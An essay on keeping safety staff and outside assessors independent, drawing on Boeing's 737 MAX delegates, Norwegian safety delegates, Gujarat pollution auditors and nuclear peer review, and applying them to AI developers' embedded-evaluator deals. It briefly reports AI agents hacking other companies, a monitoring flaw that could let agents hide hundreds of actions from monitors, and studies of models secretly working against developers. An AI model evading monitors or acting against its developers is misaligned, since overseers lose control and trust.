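The FAA meant to delegate mainly routine, low-risk work. On the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 but had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). A 2019 review by several countries' aviation authorities found that 45 FAA employees, 24 of them engineers, oversaw about 1,500 Boeing delegates.

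Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty data from a single sensor.

The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, concluded that the delegates could not act independently of Boeing on the MAX. In several cases, delegates knew of important safety problems but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. Some had raised the problems inside the company. According to the trade magazine Business Jet Traveler, a delegate raised concerns internally in 2016, but they did not lead to adequate design changes.

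Boeing had evidence of pressure on its delegates from a survey it ran in November 2016. More than 520 took part, and 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. Of that group, 80 percent had experienced it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of being both the FAA's representative and Boeing's technical expert. According to a letter from DeFazio and Larsen, who chaired the House committee and its aviation subcommittee, 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting pressure.

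About 200 delegates, 39 percent of the 520 who responded, reported pressure. Delegates under pressure may have been more likely to respond, but even if nobody else felt any, those 200 would be roughly one in seven of the 1,500 delegates in the later count. The survey did not measure how often anyone gave in. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that 97 percent of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure, so ignorance of the procedure was not the main problem.

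The FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020, as Claims Journal (2020) reported.

This evidence does not prove that delegation always fails. The committee investigated only Boeing's programme, and US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers' employees were already doing much of the certification work. It is also uncertain whether more independent delegates would have stopped MCAS. The House report says only that a fuller FAA review might have prevented the crashes.

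### The reforms after the crashes

In 2021, Boeing separated the administration of its delegates from the design engineers and business units. The next year it created an ombudsperson to advise the delegates. Congress had meanwhile ordered an outside review. A panel of experts spent a year on it, held more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. Its February 2024 report contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

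The panel found that the reorganisation had reduced, but not removed, the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Managers could still retaliate through salary and through furlough rankings, which determine who stops work first when the company cuts back. Some delegates reported that their assignments were changed without their asking after they raised concerns. The supervisor who controlled a delegate's pay and career also took part in Boeing's required annual audit of her work for the FAA. Some engineers hardly ever dealt with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, so their independence had changed only "on paper".

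The panel did not report how many delegates suffered retaliation, and Boeing could not give it any measurements of whether the reforms had worked. Boeing's lawyers had also briefed some of the employees before their interviews, which may have made them more guarded. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations (FAA statement, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, 2024). Senator Maria Cantwell said that interference was still occurring (*Cantwell Opening Remarks at Hearing with FAA's Independent Expert Panel*).

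Efforts to protect the delegates' independence also seem to have reduced informal help among engineers. Delegates and other engineers told the FAA panel that they hesitated to discuss compliance with each other because an argument could look like interference. As colleagues retired, experienced delegates spent more of their time on FAA tasks and had less time to train younger engineers. A protected AI assessor could become similarly isolated if engineers stopped showing her early results for fear that anything they said might become evidence.

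### Why legal authority did not protect the delegates

The FAA could give a delegate the power to reject a design, but Boeing controlled her salary, assignments and chances of promotion. Suppose an engineer earning $150,000 refuses to approve a test, and her next raise is 2 percent instead of 3. She loses about $1,500 a year for as long as she stays, and she will find it very hard to prove that the refusal was the reason. The law prohibited interference, but a manager could cause this loss without mentioning the test.

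Raising safety concerns was also risky. The panel learned that managers who decided on pay and discipline might also investigate safety reports from within their own reporting chain. Many employees distrusted the anonymity of Boeing's reporting portal and preferred to tell their manager, who sometimes had the most reason to want the concern dropped.

Even after two fatal crashes, product safety accounted for about 4 percent of Boeing executives' annual bonus for 2022, by the panel's calculation. A manager who delayed deliveries to support a delegate probably had more to lose than to gain.

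Even a delegate willing to accept the personal consequences needed the FAA to support her. The panel heard of cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled delegates and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting them. The House report also found that senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own experts over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

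It would have helped to take decisions about delegates' pay and promotion away from the managers responsible for the aircraft's schedule. It would also have helped to require delegates to pass serious concerns to the FAA, because reporting bad news would then be part of their job and wouldn't look disloyal.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the Boeing case to AI. They argue that safety staff need a reporting line insulated from release schedules, and authority to delay or halt deployment that managers under pressure to release cannot override. They also want companies to answer safety objections in writing. Both proposals are sensible responses to what happened at Boeing. But they study three famous disasters, and they accept that these show how such failures happen rather than how often. Their sample would leave out companies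 whose safety staff were equally dependent but that had no disaster.

### The Norwegian right to halt work

Norway's Working Environment Act lets some ordinary employees halt dangerous work, a power that Boeing's delegates lacked. Employees elect safety delegates from among themselves. A safety delegate can halt work if she believes that workers' lives or health are in immediate danger and that nothing else will avert it. The work then stays halted until state labour inspectors decide whether it may continue. She must tell the employer at once and explain why, and may stop only as much work as she thinks necessary.

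The law also deals with several of the problems at Boeing. Colleagues choose the delegate, so management can't pick someone compliant. The employer must ensure that the role doesn't reduce her income or worsen her conditions. She is not liable for the company's losses from a stoppage, even if the danger turns out to have been small. An inspector makes the final decision, so she doesn't have to persuade her own manager.

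Such a right can work without anyone using it, as the threat of a public resignation can, so its benefits are hard to measure. Norwegian workplaces also differ from others in many ways, including strong unions, so a good safety record there would not show how much this right contributed.

The right to stop work is most useful when the danger is visible and a short halt removes it. A safety delegate can see that a trench is about to collapse, but an AI assessor more often has an ambiguous test result and a fear about how strangers may use the model in six months. She could therefore rarely claim that the danger was immediate. Most of the people at risk would also be outside the company and have no vote on who represents them.

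### Officers whom the company may not punish

European Union law protects a company's internal privacy specialist but gives her no power to stop what the company does. The General Data Protection Regulation requires public bodies, and companies that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. The company must involve her early and give her the resources she needs. It may not instruct her how to do her job, or dismiss or penalise her for doing it. She reports directly to top management.

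The ban on penalties goes further than a ban on dismissal by covering the pay and promotion decisions that made Boeing's delegates vulnerable. But an officer who gets a poor raise still has to show that her advice was the reason. Germany avoids part of this difficulty by requiring a company to have a serious reason for dismissing an officer it had to appoint, even if the dismissal is unrelated to privacy. The EU's highest court accepted that rule in 2022, as long as it does not protect an officer who is no longer qualified or fails in her duties.

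The regulation also restricts what other jobs the officer may hold. In 2020, the Belgian data protection authority fined a company €50,000 because its officer also ran the compliance, risk management and audit departments, and so had to monitor decisions she had helped to make. AI developers should take this conflict of interest seriously, because the people best qualified to judge a model have often helped to build it.

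A data protection officer can give honest advice, but management makes the decision and can ignore the advice. The officer's influence depends on whether executives fear the regulator or the public, as it did for the privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed. Legal protection mainly improves the information executives receive, which is useful, but an AI standard that copied it would still leave release decisions to management.

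### Banks with stronger risk officers

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) offers evidence that a senior, well-paid risk officer makes a company safer. They studied more than 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) and built an index of how strong and independent each one's risk management was. The index covered whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive and among the five best-paid, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, how often the board's risk committee met, and whether the committee's members had banking experience.

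Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower tail risk during it. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk by how far a bank's shares fell on its worst trading days. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

Careful banks may choose strong risk officers. If a cautious board would have avoided risky mortgages anyway, the officer may have added little. Ellul and Yerramilli partly address this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any constant difference in caution between banks. This comparison can't rule out that a bank grew more cautious and, for that reason, both promoted its risk officer and cut its risks.

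The same difficulty limits what the study can show about the effects of a law. These banks chose how much power to give the officer, while a law would mainly affect companies that had chosen not to give that power. A reluctant company could comply by making a weak appointment with an impressive title. The results still give some reason to look at pay as well as titles. A regulator could ask an AI developer how its head of safety's pay compares with that of the executives whose releases she may oppose, which the developer would find harder to answer with an organisation chart.

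### Meta's automated reviews

A company can keep a required safety function while removing most of the people who exercised judgment in it, as Meta may have done. Its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), announced in 2019, included a $5 billion penalty and an order to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch. The order also required Meta to set up an independent privacy committee on its board and appoint compliance officers whom only that committee could remove. On paper, these terms are stronger than anything in current AI law.

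In May 2025, NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of conditions to meet before launch. Previously, human reviewers had to approve most product changes. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex problems. But according to NPR, the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

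In October 2025, news outlets reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of privacy compliance, wrote in an internal message that automation had replaced many manual reviews and made the results more accurate and reliable.

The reports establish that Meta was replacing human review, but not that privacy got worse or that Meta broke the order. Automation might even help, because tired reviewers make mistakes on routine cases, and automating those could leave reviewers more time for difficult ones. Much depends on which cases the system sends to a person. If a product team misses a danger when it answers the questionnaire, the case looks routine and nobody with more experience sees it. A regulator who enforced an order by counting completed reviews would not detect the missed danger.

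A standard for AI developers could prevent some of this by requiring a named person to approve certain decisions and record her reasons. It could also require people to recheck a random sample of automated decisions. Neither requirement would stop a company from giving that person 200 decisions a day to approve, so a regulator should ask how many she reviews and how often she rejects one.

### Committees, officers and auditors at AI developers

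AI developers have created several of these roles voluntarily. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had consolidated its safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee whose leaders serve one-year terms. Rotation brings in new ideas, but a leader who will soon need a job on another team has a reason to avoid antagonizing that team.

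OpenAI had also twice changed the head of its Preparedness team, which handled catastrophic risks, within a year and without a public announcement. It reassigned Aleksander Mądry in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later moved to healthcare work, apparently by choice. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role there who was "empowered at all". A rule against dismissal would not have kept him in his post, because OpenAI did not dismiss him. (Its dismissals of other staff raise separate questions about retaliation.)

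In October 2024, Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as its Responsible Scaling Officer. Colleagues would find a co-founder hard to ignore, and he has less to fear from a bad performance review than an employee does. However, he shared responsibility for the research he had to judge. European privacy law would probably treat a similar combination of jobs as a conflict of interest. A developer may have to choose between an officer with influence and an independent one, or appoint both.

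*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recommends a separate team that checks whether the company's risk management works. The proposal follows a structure common in banking, with three "lines". Product teams are responsible for the risks they create, risk specialists advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check both. The auditors are independent of senior management and report to the board. If the head of safety tells the board that a model poses little biological risk, the auditors tell the board how far to trust that conclusion.

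Internal auditors could ask why the safety team skipped a test, sit in on discussions of the results, check whether the company followed its own framework, and receive complaints from staff. Schuett points out that part-time board members otherwise depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. If a manager asks for a third run of a test, an auditor in the meeting can report that to the board, whereas an outsider would see only the final score.

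Schuett, who works at GovAI, acknowledges that internal audit creates friction and could delay releases, that senior managers often find informal ways to influence it, and that few people know both auditing and AI. He also notes that internal audit is linked with better controls and less fraud in other industries, but most of the evidence doesn't prove that it caused them. When he revised the paper in 2024, no leading AI developer seemed to have an internal audit team. The European code has since asked signatories to assign responsibility for internal assurance, and internal audit is one way to provide it.

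Internal audit can also take staff from the safety team. If a developer moves two of its 20 safety researchers into audit and does not replace them, it loses a tenth of its testing staff. That loss would easily be justified if the two auditors found that a biology test was giving false reassurance, but not if they only checked documents.

The White House Accord's independent board committee would give internal auditors somebody to report to. A board can overrule the chief executive, which safety staff can't. But OpenAI's directors had that power when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and some had to resign after staff and the public objected. The directors reportedly felt he had withheld information. Better information might have helped them make their case, but they also needed support from people the company depended on.

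Current standards leave many of the important powers with the executives who decide on releases:

| Power | What current AI standards say |
| --- | --- |
| Halting training or a release while someone reviews an objection | No standard gives this to safety staff |
| Appointing and removing the head of safety | Left to the company |
| Setting safety staff's pay and promotion | Left to the company |
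| Allocating staff and computing power to safety | The European code promises enough, but the company decides how much that is |
| Taking a disagreement to the board | The Accord provides for reports to a board committee, but gives no individual a right to a hearing |
| Telling the regulator that safety staff disagreed | Companies file the risk summaries, and no standard requires them to include dissent |

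The last gap is the easiest to fill. California could require each summary of risk from internal use to include any written objection from the person who led the assessment, along with the company's answer. This would take little time, and assessors would no longer have to choose between staying silent and going to the regulator without telling their employer. Companies might discourage written objections, so an assessor who has none should also have to sign a statement saying so.

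Protecting safety staff's pay is also fairly simple. The board committee could approve the head of safety's salary and any decision to remove or reassign her, as Meta's privacy committee does for the removal of compliance officers. She could then set her staff's pay without approval from the product managers whose models they assess.

A power to halt work needs more care. A permanent veto would make one person responsible for a decision worth billions of dollars, and the company would try hard to appoint someone who would never use it. A temporary halt is more realistic. The head of safety could, for example, delay a release for two weeks if she gave written reasons, after which the board committee would have to decide. If a six-month delay costs $100 million, as in the earlier example, two weeks would cost about $8 million, which is enough to make her careful but not enough to threaten the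 company.

The Norwegian law gives the final decision to a state inspector instead of the employer. A board committee is a weaker substitute because its members have a duty to the company's shareholders and may know less about the model than either side in the dispute. To take the inspector's place, an AI regulator would need staff who could examine the model and decide within days.

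## Bringing in inspectors and outside assessors

Boeing's delegates depended on the company for promotion. An outside assessor doesn't depend on the developer in that way, but she may depend on it for her next contract and for access to the models she has to judge.

An outside assessor's visit can help the internal safety team. Suppose a head of safety has been asking for months to have a gap in the company's monitoring closed. If the assessor finds the same gap, the head of safety can show the report to executives who thought she was overcautious. The assessor may also find something the team never thought to look for, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against such blind spots as a reason for outside tests. The visit also gives engineers who have put off documenting a safeguard a deadline.

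From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

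If managers rely on outside checking, it weakens the safety team. Suppose the team catches 80 percent of the serious faults in a new model, and an assessor catches half of those it misses. Together they catch 90 percent. If management then shrinks the team until it catches 60 percent, together they catch 80 percent, and the company is no safer than before the assessor came. The real loss would probably be larger, because assessors work from the team's records and explanations.

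Staff may also prepare for the check instead of looking for faults. If they know which tests the assessor will run, they have a reason to run those first and put off the others. Assessors take up staff time as well. If each of six assessors needs half a day of a researcher's time every week, a four-month visit takes about 10 staff-weeks.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what makes outside auditors honest comes from Gujarat, India. The state requires many polluting factories to have a yearly private audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who reported to the state's pollution regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement.

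The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. Each of the others got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

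The factories under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Someone at the factories must have run the filters more or changed the process, so internal effort on pollution almost certainly rose. But Duflo and colleagues measured emissions, so their results can't show who made the effort or whether it took effort away from other work, such as protecting the factory's workers.

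The new system changed at once who chose the auditor, who paid and who rechecked the readings, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. More frequent checks would probably not have achieved the same result. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes an experiment that Duflo and colleagues also ran in Gujarat over the same period, on government inspections. They doubled the rate of inspections at some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. They suggest that the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than visits to factories the inspectors chose themselves.

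### Workplace inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency has sent inspectors to randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that the agency could have selected but didn't. The inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs in the years that followed, with no detectable harm to employment, sales or business survival.

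This is strong evidence about outcomes but weak evidence about internal effort. Injuries could have fallen because managers started listening to their own safety staff, or because the inspector ordered a guard for a dangerous machine, which protects workers for years without further attention.

An inspection may also correct managers' mistakes about what safety costs. Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, compared American plants that were fined after surprise inspections with similar inspected plants that were not. Plants with fines below $100 per worker increased employment by about 5 percent relative to the unfined plants, and were about half as likely to close. Those with higher fines lost about 1 percent of their jobs and were 70 percent more likely to close. Watson suggests that managers overlook some measures that would pay for themselves, and that low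 fines tend to go with these cheaper fixes, though he does not observe what managers believed. Still, most AI safety teams probably have a list of cheap fixes they have not made, and an inspector might prompt them to make some.

Interviews show more of what happens inside the company. For *Motivating Management* (2004), Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan interviewed managers at 34 chemical and electroplating firms in two American states. One electroplating boss had told his workers, "If we get a fine your raise is gone." Large chemical companies worried less about penalties, and most of those that were sensitive about their reputation did much more than the law required. In a related survey of 233 firms, most respondents said that hearing about penalties against other firms had led them to review, and often strengthen, their own prevention programme. Hearing about these penalties also reassured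 them that competitors who cheated would probably not get away with it.

The managers' accounts describe external standards complementing internal safety work, though managers may flatter themselves when they explain their own good behaviour. The accounts also suggest that a large AI developer would respond to an inspection more because of what the public might learn than because of the fine.

### When companies keep promises to police themselves

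Most AI developers' arrangements with outside assessors rest on promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested when a similar promise led to better compliance, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Some of these facilities had committed to police themselves under a federal policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations.

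Facilities were more likely to follow through on a commitment to regulate themselves if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of penalties or had a poor compliance record. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can make use of a company's sense of obligation but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

This reflects internal effort more directly than injury or emissions figures do, because only people inside a company can carry out its promise to police itself. The evidence is still indirect, since government records don't show how staff spent their time. Companies also chose whether to make the promise, and regulators chose whom to watch, so differences between the facilities could explain part of the result.

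If the same pattern holds for AI, a promise made after a scandal needs more outside attention than one made at another time. Both promises described next came within two months of the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had hacked other companies.

### What Anthropic promised

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with continuing access to a developer's internal systems, documents or staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for his company. Both described this access as similar to an employee's.

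Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded assessor six days later. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes broad terms. Assessors can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. They can also report incidents and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that many details were still open and that no standard existed for what assessors should see or how they should report it.

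The financial terms are weaker. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies, and NPR found no mention of this potential conflict in either company's press release. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators independent. One condition was that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, and Accenture seems not to meet it.

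ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that the deal is not exclusive. Anthropic has since announced employee-like access for a team from METR and early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and free use of computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

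### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table combines terms from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements at length, with details from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

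| Assessor | What it may see | Which employees it may speak to | What it may publish | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, code, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, within agreed claims and periods | Those OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names | Two reports, after OpenAI removes confidential information | Not reported |
| METR | Versions of the model, test records and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information | METR says it takes no money from AI companies |
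| Transluce | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and their results, and safety case documents | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Findings, except results about internal-only models | Not reported |
| Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, to study what happens inside a model during training | Unclear, but it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Lessons and findings as the work goes on | Not reported |

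Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests, and the two plan a longer assessment in early 2027. METR can set its own priorities for examining one reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. The run has already produced records, so OpenAI's staff can't do much to prepare for the check.

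Goodfire's role is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. That could help the internal team a great deal, but thezvi thinks it looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

The assessors' payment terms deserve more attention. Neither ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* nor Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports who pays them. Stan Ventures, a marketing blog, reports that OpenAI's earlier testing programme gave assessors money or subsidised computing power that did not depend on their results.

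The rules on publication have improved. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the work, a requirement METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Apollo, by contrast, can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

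Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo may report the refusal. This seems a reasonable way to keep rumours out of a report, although it lets OpenAI delay awkward findings.

Results will take time, since Apollo's four months can't end before mid-March 2027. The accounts outsiders have published so far of their work inside OpenAI predate these agreements, and some of that work was rushed. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

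### Pre-approved staff and missing messages

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

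Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also thought the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why auditors were still negotiating for access that Altman had already offered in public. Nobody had a good answer. thezvi welcomes the agreements as a first step but points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is part of what Anthropic says its assessors will do. Mother Jones is harsher and objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

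OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about what they have learned informally.

The first part of the reply is true, and Anthropic had made the same point in September. But OpenAI had plenty of proposals to draw on. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute had already defined four levels of assurance for audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). OpenAI had published its own advice in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). In October, METR had proposed that assessors ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The lack of an agreed standard also doesn't explain why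 OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised.

Developers have reasons for caution. They worry that assessors could pass trade secrets to competitors. Litigation is another reason, since lawyers defending a case rarely want outsiders reading staff messages, and California sued OpenAI in the same week as the announcement.

A safety team might also have doubts about giving assessors access to Slack. If researchers know that an assessor can read every message, some will have their frank conversations by phone instead, much as engineers at Boeing became wary of talking to delegates. It would be better to let assessors choose particular incidents and release decisions and read the messages about those. They would see how the company handled a warning without reading everything its staff write.

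### Choosing the assessor and the terms

The Gujarat experiment is a good reason not to let executives choose the assessors who may delay their releases. A regulator could instead assign an assessor at random from a list of qualified organisations, and Illinois could do this for its yearly audits from 2028. The list would be short, and some organisations would have conflicts of interest, but random assignment from even three would weaken an assessor's incentive to please the developer. Until a regulator does this, the independent board committee in the White House Accord could choose the assessor. The company should still be able to reject an individual for security reasons, as long as it explains them to the committee in writing.

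Whoever assigns the assessor should also pay a second assessor to recheck some of the work. Suppose the first assessor runs 50 tests and reports 5 of them too favourably. If the second repeats 10 tests chosen at random, there is a 69 percent chance that they include at least one of the five. AI test results vary more than pollution readings, so the second assessor would need the same version of the model and the same settings, and a small difference between the two results would be only weak evidence of misreporting.

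Assessors' fees should come from a pool funded by all the large developers, which is roughly what Anthropic says it wants in the long term. That would not remove the dependence METR describes, because an organisation that needs access to unreleased models can fear losing that access as much as losing a fee. A fixed term of two or three years, with guaranteed access throughout, would help with both fears. Developers could still refuse to renew the term if they chose the assessor, so changing the payment method would help much less by itself.

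The most valuable permission for staff contact lets employees approach the assessor themselves. Suppose 3 of a company's 100 engineers know about a serious fault. An assessor who interviews 10 engineers at random has a 27 percent chance of meeting at least one of the three. If the company selects the 10, it could leave out all three without anyone lying. If all 100 may contact her privately, she can learn of the fault if just one of the three comes forward. She should also be free to choose whom she interviews, because employees don't always know that what they have seen matters.

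Somebody has to decide who sees the findings first. If management sees them before the safety team does, the head of safety may learn of a fault in her tests from an angry executive, and her staff will be less open with the next assessor. If only the safety team sees them, it can repair the fault quickly but may also persuade the assessor to tone down the report. American nuclear peer reviewers take their findings to the company's chief executive, which gets the findings attention but leaves the board dependent on what he passes on.

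A sensible compromise would be for the assessor to send the safety team a draft five working days before management and the board committee receive the report. The team could correct factual errors and begin repairs, and the assessor would attach a list of every change the team had requested. If someone could exploit a flaw immediately, the assessor should tell the team and the board committee on the same day.

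## Using industry peer review, with and without a regulator behind it

Outside assessors usually know less about a developer's systems than the people who built them. Staff at another developer would know more than these assessors, but they work for a competitor. Two American industries have tried to make companies answer to their peers. Nuclear operators began inspecting one another after the Three Mile Island accident, and chemical companies adopted a common code after the Bhopal accident.

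### How nuclear operators inspect one another

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and one of its reactors partly melted down. Barkett and colleagues write that operators had got used to handling small faults without reporting or analysing them, so warnings never reached anyone with the authority to act. The same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

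Later that year, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first chairman explained that an accident at any plant would affect every other plant: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* takes this quote from Joseph Rees's 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. An accident could also affect the other plants financially, because the federal Price-Anderson Act requires the owners of all other reactors to contribute if the damage exceeds the plant's own insurance.

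Suppose a safeguard costs one company $50 million and prevents a 10 percent chance of an accident that would cost each of ten companies $100 million. The safeguard saves the ten companies together $100 million on average, but the company that pays for it saves only $10 million. That company probably won't buy the safeguard unless the other nine pressure it.

INPO applies that pressure through inspections. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced employees from other plants visits each station, watches people work, and judges them against standards the industry helped to write. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* describes how INPO writes up any serious gaps it finds. Members can also compare their plants with the rest of the industry on a shared data system.

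Each plant receives a confidential grade. The inspectors brief its chief executive, who later compares results with the heads of the other companies at an annual conference. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, every member takes part, and INPO aims for excellence rather than compliance with regulations. That aim gives a plant's safety staff a reason to do more than the law requires.

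The grades also affect insurance premiums. Devanney, a blogger who rates INPO's inspectors far above the government's, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

If peer pressure fails, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then inspected each plant itself and ordered one to shut down. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. The NRC closed it in 1987 after learning that control-room operators slept on duty. INPO then sent a damning report to the company, whose two top executives soon left.

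A safety manager at a nuclear company probably benefits a good deal from INPO's peer reviews. Her chief executive will have to explain a poor grade to people he respects, so he has a reason to listen to her before the inspectors arrive. Her staff also learn from the plants they inspect. But these benefits are inferred from how INPO works, because its members have not published figures on how much voluntary safety work their staff do.

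### Why reactors ran better

Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that a year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time, compared with more than 90 percent in the three years before the article. Rees concluded that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. His book, a detailed case study, has no comparison group because every American nuclear operator joined INPO at about the same time.

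The improvement has several other possible causes. The NRC tightened its rules after the accident, and the modifications it ordered kept reactors shut for long periods, so the starting figure of 60 percent was unusually low. Some of the worst plants closed in the 1990s, which raised the average. Then many states opened their electricity markets to competition. From 1999, utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to companies that earned more when the reactors ran more, and a few large companies came to own many of them.

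The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram compared reactors that went through these changes with those that did not. They found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10 percent improvement in operating performance, mostly because outages became rarer and shorter. Catherine Hausman found that safety did not get worse after the sales and improved on some measures.

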